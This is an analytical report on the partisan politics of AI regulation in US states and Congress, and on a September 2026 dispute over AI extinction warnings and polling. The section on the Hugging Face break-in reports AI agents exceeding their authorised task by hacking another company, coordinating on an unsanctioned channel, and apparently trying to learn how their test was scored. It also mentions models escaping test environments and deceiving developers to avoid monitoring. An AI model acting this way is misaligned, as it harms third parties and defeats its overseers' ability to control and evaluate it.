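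The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. About 2% responded, from 129 offices in 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California took part. Those who responded were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Because the sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a gap between the parties can be as large as 18 points.

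The two parties agreed on general principles. Of all the legislators, 96% wanted careful management of AI and 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formally regulating it.

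Legislators also judged particular uses of AI. The table gives the share who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| Policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |

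Only the gaps between the parties on weapons and policing are too large to be due to chance. The parties already disagreed about policing and military force, but neither had a traditional position on self-driving cars.

Jacobson and colleagues looked for patterns in the answers 91 legislators gave to 12 questions at the start of 2022. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, separated legislators who stressed innovation from those who stressed ethics and regulation, and had little to do with party. A second pattern, which accounted for another 21%, did follow party.

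### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues describe four partisan triggers, which are features of a debate that lead legislators to fall back on their party's usual position.

The way a bill's supporters define the problem can divide legislators, as happened in Idaho in 2019. Representative Chaney, a Republican, proposed a bill that originally required proof of no bias in software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial. The bill's supporters warned about racial bias, but one opponent denied that such bias existed, and another called it "a theoretical potential problem". Chaney then argued that the real problem was secrecy, because nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. He dropped the bias requirement, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously, since even legislators who disagreed about racism could agree that the public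 should be able to inspect the software.

In Illinois, the policy tool, meaning what the law makes people do, triggered some Republican opposition. A 2019 law, supported by both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021 legislators proposed requiring employers who rely only on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The proposal had no penalties, and a Republican supporter described it as "dipping our toe in the water". It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it because they thought reporting would burden small businesses. The problem being addressed had also changed from privacy to racial bias, so the new tool may not be the only reason they objected.

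Who takes part in the debate over a bill can also divide legislators. In 2021 Colorado debated a bill against discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes, while 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses testified against it, both from the industry that makes the technology. Some Republicans voted for that bill, including vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

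Businesses don't always push Republicans away from regulation. In Idaho, the trade association for bail bond companies helped draft Chaney's bill. Those companies earn money when courts require bail, which risk-assessment software threatened to replace.

The fourth trigger is the existing policy area to which legislators attach the issue. Political scientists call such an area a policy subsystem, which includes the people who regularly work on a subject and their alliances, habits and favourite solutions. An AI bill that becomes part of criminal justice policy gets drawn into existing disputes about criminal justice. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, and Jacobson and colleagues think this helped keep it out of the usual party fight over policing.

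### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area with the most favourable politics. Legislators can do this with AI because it fits into so many areas. For example, a legislator who wants landlords to have their tenant-screening software audited could present the bill as a civil rights measure, which would please her Democratic colleagues but might put off Republicans. She could instead present it as a privacy measure and let tenants see the data that landlords hold on them. Or she could include it in a general bill on automated decisions, an area too new to have settled sides. Her choice would change the committee, the witnesses and probably the votes.

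Subsystem shopping differs from the older idea of venue shopping, in which campaigners choose the institution most likely to help them, such as a court instead of a legislature. A subsystem shopper may stay in the same legislature and change what the bill is about.

The clearest evidence comes from Idaho, where a witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about how government uses technology. The evidence from Colorado is weaker, because records of hearings do not always show why sponsors drafted a bill in a particular way. Sponsors there may have covered schools and police in one bill to attract votes, or simply because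 both used facial recognition.

### What four case studies can show

The triggers varied together, so the cases can't show how much each one mattered.

| Law | Whose use of AI | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Government | Open the software to inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Business | Tell applicants and get consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Business | Report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
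| Colorado, 2021 | Business | Test for discrimination and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Government | Pause purchases of facial recognition | Some Republicans in favour |

Colorado's pause on facial recognition won more Republican votes than its testing rule for insurers, even though a pause is stricter, so strictness alone does not explain Republican opposition. Republicans may simply accept limits on government more easily than limits on business. Both laws on government use won their votes, while the laws on business kept solid Republican support only when they required little.

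The study also covers only bills that became law. State legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills in those four years, and the case studies cover five. Party conflict may have stopped many of the others. Suppose 50 of 100 bills divide the parties, and 5 of those pass, along with 15 of the other 50. Three-quarters of the resulting laws would be bipartisan, although only half the bills were. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose enacted laws partly because these have fuller records, and they expect the same triggers to operate in bills that fail. That is plausible, but confirming it would require studying failed bills.

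They also warn that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one. Such an agreement would end as soon as someone proposed a stronger rule, as began to happen in Illinois.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Support for regulating AI rose sharply among local US officials after ChatGPT's release, especially among Republicans. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) analysed surveys of elected county, city and township officials from spring 2022 (524 people) and spring 2023 (504 different people). The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

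The partisan gap halved, from 32 points to 16. The margin of error on that change is about 11 points by the simple formula. But in the researchers' own model, which adjusts for other characteristics and for the number of tests, the overall rise in support was statistically significant and the narrowing of the gap was not.

The officials also judged whether particular policies would benefit the country. Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the estimated difference between the parties is twice the reported coefficient. The coefficient for a universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) is −0.859, which gives a gap of about 1.7 points on a five-point scale of agreement. The table shows some of the policies on which the parties differed significantly. Democrats were more favourable to all of them.

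| Policy | Partisan gap on a five-point scale |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Wage subsidies | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Stricter rules for AI in parole and sentencing | 0.8 |
| Bias audits of AI used in hiring | 0.8 |
| Rules to ensure AI is safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for people whose jobs are at risk | 0.6 |

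These estimates are for 2022, and none of the gaps changed significantly the following year. They are less certain than the sample size suggests, because each official saw only five of the 15 policies and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically.

The biggest gaps between the parties were over taxes and welfare, which divided them long before AI. There was no significant gap on stricter data privacy rules, which 80% of officials supported. Democrats and Republicans also had similar expectations about most of AI's effects. This fits the idea that party divisions come more from the proposed remedy and the policy area than from AI itself. More than half the officials said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, which would give them more reason to follow their party once it took a position.

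### The fight over state AI laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so the first rules for the most powerful models came from states. After a dispute over a stricter California bill, SB 1047, state legislators shifted from making developers liable for harm to requiring transparency, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Legislators in California, New York and Michigan introduced bills requiring developers to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The California and New York bills, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, became law.

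In 2025, supporters of a single national approach tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They put it in a budget bill, which Senate rules restrict to budget matters. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to solve that problem by requiring states to comply with the moratorium to get funds from a federal broadband programme.

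The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, but senators agreed less than that margin suggests. Nearly all the committee members who had worked on the moratorium must have voted to remove it, and some of them probably still wanted to override state laws but saw that they had lost.

Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration dismissed national security risks from AI for months and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. In his account, officials changed their tone after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

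In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but that the override would make it do more harm than good.

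The federal draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws define a catastrophe as the result of a single incident, while the draft had no such limit. But the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, and its list of critical safety incidents left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring.

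In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the override of state laws. FAI, an American think tank, explains that the bill would override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for the most advanced models. States would generally keep their power to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

Senators negotiated a different bargain in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports a draft that would place a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The first two provisions gave people who wanted strong rules a reason to accept the third, but not everyone did. Later that week, a group of organisations sent senators a letter, published by ARI (2026), urging them not to trade strong state laws for weaker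 federal ones. The signatories included the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

### Three federal bills in December 2026

By December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act for comparison.

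| Proposal | Republican sponsors | Democratic sponsors | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | National rules that override some new state laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | None | Trahan | Checks by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | None | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before a model's release |
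| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Maloy | Jacobs, Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and liability |

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the July sponsors. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in December but had not put his name to her new version.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and requiring human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues see this delay as the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly.

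### Which triggers are visible in Congress

The way the problem is defined seems to be helping the parties work together. Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators cooperated more easily on problems that seemed new, and AI agents that escape their developers' control are a new problem. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs refers to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor from Utah, stresses that companies should show they have "done their homework". Neither mentions racial bias, which split legislators in Illinois and Colorado.

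Senator Schiff (2026) describes the danger in more alarming terms. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he writes of an "existential threat to humankind" and compares AI to social media, which he thinks Congress failed to regulate. His bill has no Republican sponsor, but its licensing system may be as much of an obstacle to Republican support as his language.

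The policy tools don't divide the parties as neatly as the state studies would predict, since several Republicans have backed strong measures. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on Kennedy's plan, a safety bill from his fellow Republican Josh Hawley, and a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. In October, after President Trump had attacked safety advocates, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Brett Guthrie, also supported a kill switch, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Hashim and colleagues think that even the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would largely put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

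However, supporting a kill switch is easier than agreeing on a complete bill. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce such a bill within a week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. This looks like the pseudo-consensus that Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where agreement weakened once legislators had to settle the details.

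Whether a bill overrides state law may be what divides lawmakers most, though not simply by party. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors when it overrode some state laws and no Republican sponsors after Trahan revised it. That suggests the override mattered to them, but the revision also followed months of public argument and an election, so other causes are possible. Maloy, by contrast, praises the SAFE AI Act for letting Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Republicans who want a single national market may therefore support different bills from those who want to protect states' powers.

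AI developers are also better organised than they were in Colorado in 2022, when the facial recognition company Clearview AI sent one witness. By October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Jacobson and colleagues expected better-organised lobbying to make cooperation between the parties harder. So far the companies' lobbying hasn't produced a simple contest between business and Democrats, because their critics include groups from both left and right.

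Republicans may be more receptive to AI measures that address national security than to those that address civil rights or consumer protection. The change in the administration's tone after Mythos is consistent with this, since hacking threatens military and government systems as well as private ones. But the administration may simply have been responding to a more dangerous model. Nobody has yet studied the federal debate as closely as Jacobson and colleagues studied the states.

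Cross-party alliances also persist on narrower problems. A February 2026 list of federal AI bills from the law firm Steptoe (2026) includes one by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito against using AI to impersonate people for fraud. Another, by the Democrat Bill Foster and the Republican Pete Sessions, would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also notes some agreement on asking developers to write and publish safety plans. These measures are mostly disclosure rules and bans on widely condemned conduct, which also won support from both parties in the states.

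A list of sponsors shows who publicly supports a bill, but not how the rest of their party would vote. One Republican sponsor on the SAFE AI Act is therefore weak evidence of wider Republican support, and the lack of Republican sponsors on the MONITOR Act doesn't prove that all Republicans would oppose it. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but to enact a bill they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

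## The dispute over AI safety warnings in September 2026

In September 2026, people inside the leading AI companies warned that AI could cause human extinction, and within a week the warnings became a national political dispute. President Trump called the danger a hoax, and several pollsters surveyed Americans during the dispute. The polls offer a rare chance to see how a distrustful public responds to real warnings and a real party cue, although so much happened at once that their effects are hard to separate.

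### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI had been testing these agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack another company.

The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so people could see the incident as a minor failure or as an early sign of something much worse.

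### From a resignation to a lawsuit

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

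Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not make that decision alone.

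Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems act as people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His figure was a personal judgement, with no past cases to check it against.

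On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him. He argued that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

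Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
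3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

He also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He thought there was plenty to study by 2026. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic had taken.

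Other company leaders soon backed him. By 14 September, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) described a growing movement. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and Elon Musk also responded favourably. But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the risks overblown. A slowdown could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and the company's shares fell more than 3% on the Monday after the essay.

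On Monday 14 September, Trump attacked the warnings in a series of social media posts. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Huang during a live interview at a technology conference and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

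These posts were a strong party cue that gave Republicans who had never thought about AI safety a familiar way to understand it. Basu (2026) notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic.

More than a dozen Republicans in Congress broke with Trump and told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator John Kennedy worried that AI systems might become something like an independent species that no longer worked for people.

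A dozen is only about one in 20 of the Republicans in Congress, and those willing to criticise the president may have been the keenest to talk to a reporter. *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (Boudreaux, 2026) found other Republicans following Trump's lead. On 15 September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, defended Trump, saying the president was only rejecting predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years. Johnson also suggested that the alarm was connected to the approaching election. But the dissent continued into early October, when Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Senator Josh Hawley's campaign against AI was dividing the party.

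CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats wanted Congress to stay in session until it passed AI safeguards. The House instead adjourned early that week.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, but companies can make similar public statements without an agreement, and a court would normally want evidence of one. Amodei had already acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he had asked for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety.

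### Distrust of the people giving the warnings

Much of the hostile reaction came from distrust of AI companies rather than confidence that AI is safe, though the critics did not all want the same thing. In *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance called the companies' proposals a "Trojan horse" for regulatory capture. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that regulation could only benefit the large AI developers, because they can afford the safety teams and lawyers it requires.

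In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also distrusts the companies, but wants them more tightly controlled. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. He rejects letting the industry police itself. Both Vance and Karpf are suspicious of Amodei's motives, but Vance used that suspicion to argue against the proposed rules, while Karpf uses it to argue for rules that the companies don't control.

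Trump made a different argument, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The leaders' support for the rules is a reason to believe the warnings if the rules would hurt their own companies, but Vance's explanation is more plausible if the rules would mainly hurt smaller competitors.

Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes interviews with Republicans on Capitol Hill who seemed to trust the technology but distrusted the largest AI companies, and who dismissed the warnings as an attempt to make money. Polls that measure only distrust of companies would group these Republicans with Karpf. This may help explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in technology firms did not predict support for regulation.

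Coxon was harder to dismiss as a salesman because he had given up his job, but many critics still questioned his associations and politics.

### An analysis of 10,000 posts on X

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) found that attacks on AI safety advocates rose sharply on X after Coxon resigned, and that many came from accounts with links to the AI industry or the White House. The newsletter Model Republic published the article on 25 September. Johnston works for the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, so he has a side in the dispute.

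Using AI tools and keyword searches, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. They included:

- calling the effective altruism movement a "doomer cult"
- connecting AI safety with the "woke left"
- criticising METR
- arguing that existing liability law can do the work of new regulation

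All nine had existed for a long time, and each spiked immediately after the resignation. Johnston thinks Amodei's essay probably explains the interest in METR, because Amodei had named it as a possible evaluator. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published by Foundation for Freedom Online (2026) on 21 September, is a long example of this kind of criticism. The foundation compares AI safety experts to social media moderators, whom it regards as censors. It objects to METR's work with the research organisation RAND, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government, and to the political views of METR's chief executive.

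Johnston traces much of the activity to an overlapping network. It includes the advocacy groups Leading The Future and Innovation Council Action, which he describes as affiliated with the industry, and Alliance For The Future, which opposes regulation and doesn't disclose its donors. He also names the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the technology podcast *All-In* and the White House, which shared a Pentagon account's message that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Other frequent posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as hype that helps AI companies.

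The people Johnston names give a different account. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a co-host of *All-In*, has said that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", including former Biden officials, is behind the alarm about AI. Basu reports that after Coxon's resignation Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop", connected with the election and with competition from freely available AI models. Each side was accusing the other of running a paid campaign disguised as public concern, but Sacks and his co-hosts were not replying to Johnston's analysis, which was published later.

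The analysis is good evidence that people with political or financial interests in AI took a large part in the attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated them. Attacks would be expected to spike after a viral post anyway. For example, people might normally write 1,000 posts a week about AI safety, of which 100 attack its advocates. If a resignation raises the total to 20,000 and a tenth are still attacks, the number of attacks rises to 2,000 without anyone organising it. If attacks rose to 6,000, their share would have tripled, and that would need another explanation. Johnston counts the posts that fit each line of attack, but doesn't compare them with the total number of posts on the subject.

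He looked for accounts that promoted the attacks and then examined their connections, so his findings don't show how common such connections are among critics in general. A search for posts supporting Coxon, using the same rules, might have found a similar network of advocacy groups and their funders. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI.

People with the same interests may react to the same news in the same way without consulting each other. Shared drafts, payments for posts or identical wording from supposedly independent accounts would be stronger evidence of coordination than similar reactions. The accusations against safety advocates could be true or false whether or not the critics were paid.

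Activity on X does not measure public opinion either. Johnston reports 173 million views of Coxon's posts, but one person can account for several views, and many viewers live outside the United States.

### What Americans thought that month

Most Republican voters did not adopt Trump's position straight away. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September, the two days after his posts.

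| Answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump as president | 4% | 32% | 77% |
| Approve of his handling of AI | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Put safety first on AI | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Put innovation first on AI | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 60% | 42% |

Republicans were 37 points less likely to approve of Trump's handling of AI than of his presidency. Only 18% disapproved of his handling of AI, while 42% weren't sure, so many had yet to decide and might still have followed him. The parties differed by 7 points on putting safety first, a gap small enough to be due to chance. However, someone can put safety first because they worry about hackers or harm to children and still agree with Trump that the extinction risk is a hoax.

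A few days later, YouGov found the parties much further apart on how serious the risks are. In its poll of 1,401 registered voters for the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (Economist/YouGov, 2026). If about 500 of those voters supported each party, the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of about 7 points after allowing for weighting.

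The gap between the parties is real, but one poll can't show when it appeared. In its headline, YouGov describes concerns as "rising quickly" compared with earlier polls, but national concern could rise whether or not the gap was growing. To show that the gap widened in September, YouGov would need party figures from a poll that asked the same question shortly before 8 September. With samples of this size, the gap would have to change by nearly 10 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

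Polling on a related question suggests that much of the division developed over a longer period. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. The gap opened almost entirely because liberals became more concerned. Trump's posts can't explain a change that began before them, although conservative concern may have risen and fallen again between the two polls.

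The share of all Americans who thought AI was moving too fast hardly differed between Pew's February survey and the late-September AP-NORC poll that Bull reported, but the subject probably did become more prominent. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's salience rose more in one week of September than in the whole previous year. That comparison doesn't show how salient AI had become. If the share of voters who called AI a top issue had risen by 1 point in a year and then by 2 points in a week, the claim would be true, but AI could still be a minor issue for most people.

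### The apparent recovery in October

Opinion of AI seemed to improve soon after the warnings. Navigator Research found that AI's net favourability rose from −9 in September to +1 in its poll of 1 to 5 October. Among Republicans it rose from −1 to +15, close to its December 2025 level of +17. Among men aged 55 and over it rose from −10 to +12, slightly above its December level of +10.

It is easy to fit a story to these numbers, in which the warnings alarmed Republicans and Trump then reassured them. The size of the sampling error is a reason for caution. For a net score, the margin of error is

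1.96 × √((f + u − (f − u)²) / n)

where f and u are the favourable and unfavourable shares and n is the number of people. If Navigator questioned about 1,000 people each time, the margin on each national score is about 6 points, and the margin on the change between them is about 8.4. Allowing for weighting brings that to nearly 10, about the size of the reported change. For Republicans, assuming 400 in each poll, the margin on the change is about 15 points and the reported change is 16. Navigator also chose which groups to highlight, and the most striking changes among many groups usually owe something to luck.

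The September figure may have been unusually low. If so, October's result would be a return to normal and would not need a political explanation. The political explanation also depends on when the interviews took place. If Navigator finished its September interviews before the 8th, Republican opinion had already fallen before Coxon resigned.

Republicans can't account for the whole 10-point national rise. If they were 40% of the sample, their 16-point rise added 6.4 points. Everyone else must have become about 6 points more favourable on average to add the remaining 3.6. Trump's reassurance is unlikely to have made Democrats like AI more. A general recovery after a burst of bad news, or chance, would fit better.

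Besides posting about hoaxes, Trump had held a meeting with technology companies, argued that they should regulate themselves and signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", according to Navigator's report. Most Americans (59%) said they had heard little or nothing about this, and those who had heard nothing could not have been taking a party cue from it.

Some undecided Republicans may have begun to support Trump on AI. His approval on the issue was 19% in *Trump and AI* and 33% in Navigator's October poll, while disapproval was 52% in both. However, different pollsters ran the two surveys, and Navigator found fewer people without an opinion, which could explain the higher approval figure.

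### Separating the warnings from the party cue

Even matching polls from just before and just after Trump's posts would not be enough to measure their effect. Researchers would also need to know how opinion would have changed without the posts. The usual solution is to use another group as a guide. If R and D are the shares of Republicans and Democrats who are concerned, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after, the estimate is

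(R₂ − R₁) − (D₂ − D₁)

This "difference in differences" removes the effect of anything that moved both parties equally, such as a frightening news report. It works only if the two parties would have moved by the same amount without the posts and if the posts didn't affect Democrats. Both assumptions are doubtful, because Democrats may trust scientists' warnings more than Republicans do, and an attack by Trump might make Democrats more worried.

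The following invented example shows why polls before and after September can't settle the matter.

| Change in the share concerned | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A: effect of the warnings | +8 | +8 |
| Explanation A: effect of Trump's posts | +3 | −6 |
| Explanation A: total | +11 | +2 |
| Explanation B: effect of the warnings | +11 | +2 |
| Explanation B: effect of Trump's posts | 0 | 0 |
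| Explanation B: total | +11 | +2 |

Trump's posts could explain all of the 9-point widening of the gap between the parties, or they could have had no effect, with Democrats just more open to the warnings. Poll totals would be the same in either case.

Four days passed between Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and two between the essay and Trump's posts. Daily polls could in principle separate the effects of these events, but Jones's automated survey of 11 people a day would have reached only about 44 people in the first interval and 22 in the second, far too few to compare the parties.

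Republicans also received conflicting signals. Musk, who had a net favourability of +31 among Republicans in Navigator's October poll, supported Amodei's call for slower development, and several Republican senators publicly contradicted the president. Even a perfect estimate of how Republican opinion changed would therefore measure the response to a divided party, and a united party might have changed opinion more.

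Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning Republicans to read Amodei's warning, Trump's denial, both, both plus Tillis's reply, or neither, and then comparing the groups. The experiment would probably understate the effect of hearing Trump's position for the first time, because participants who already knew it might not react much to reading it again.

Polls from November can show whether AI stayed prominent, but by then the election was also changing opinions. In the AP Voter Poll, only about three in ten voters chose an issue other than the economy or the state of democracy. Whatever rise in concern about AI Blue Rose had detected in September, AI had not become the main issue for most voters.

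## Arguments about the motives and strategy of safety advocates

Much of the September dispute was about the motives of the people giving the warnings, and that argument continued through the autumn. Critics accuse AI safety advocates, and the company leaders who agree with them, of advertising AI, diverting attention from present-day harms, seeking regulatory capture, and speaking for a wealthy network with a political slant.

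The fullest reply comes from the essayist Scott Alexander, who has worried about AI for years and helped write *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios about superintelligence. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives three reasons for rejecting the idea of a plot:

- Experts without ties to big AI companies are just as concerned as those who have them.
- The company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
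- Corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but they are weaker evidence about the effects, because someone can sincerely fear a danger and still propose rules that favour their own company.

### Warnings as advertising

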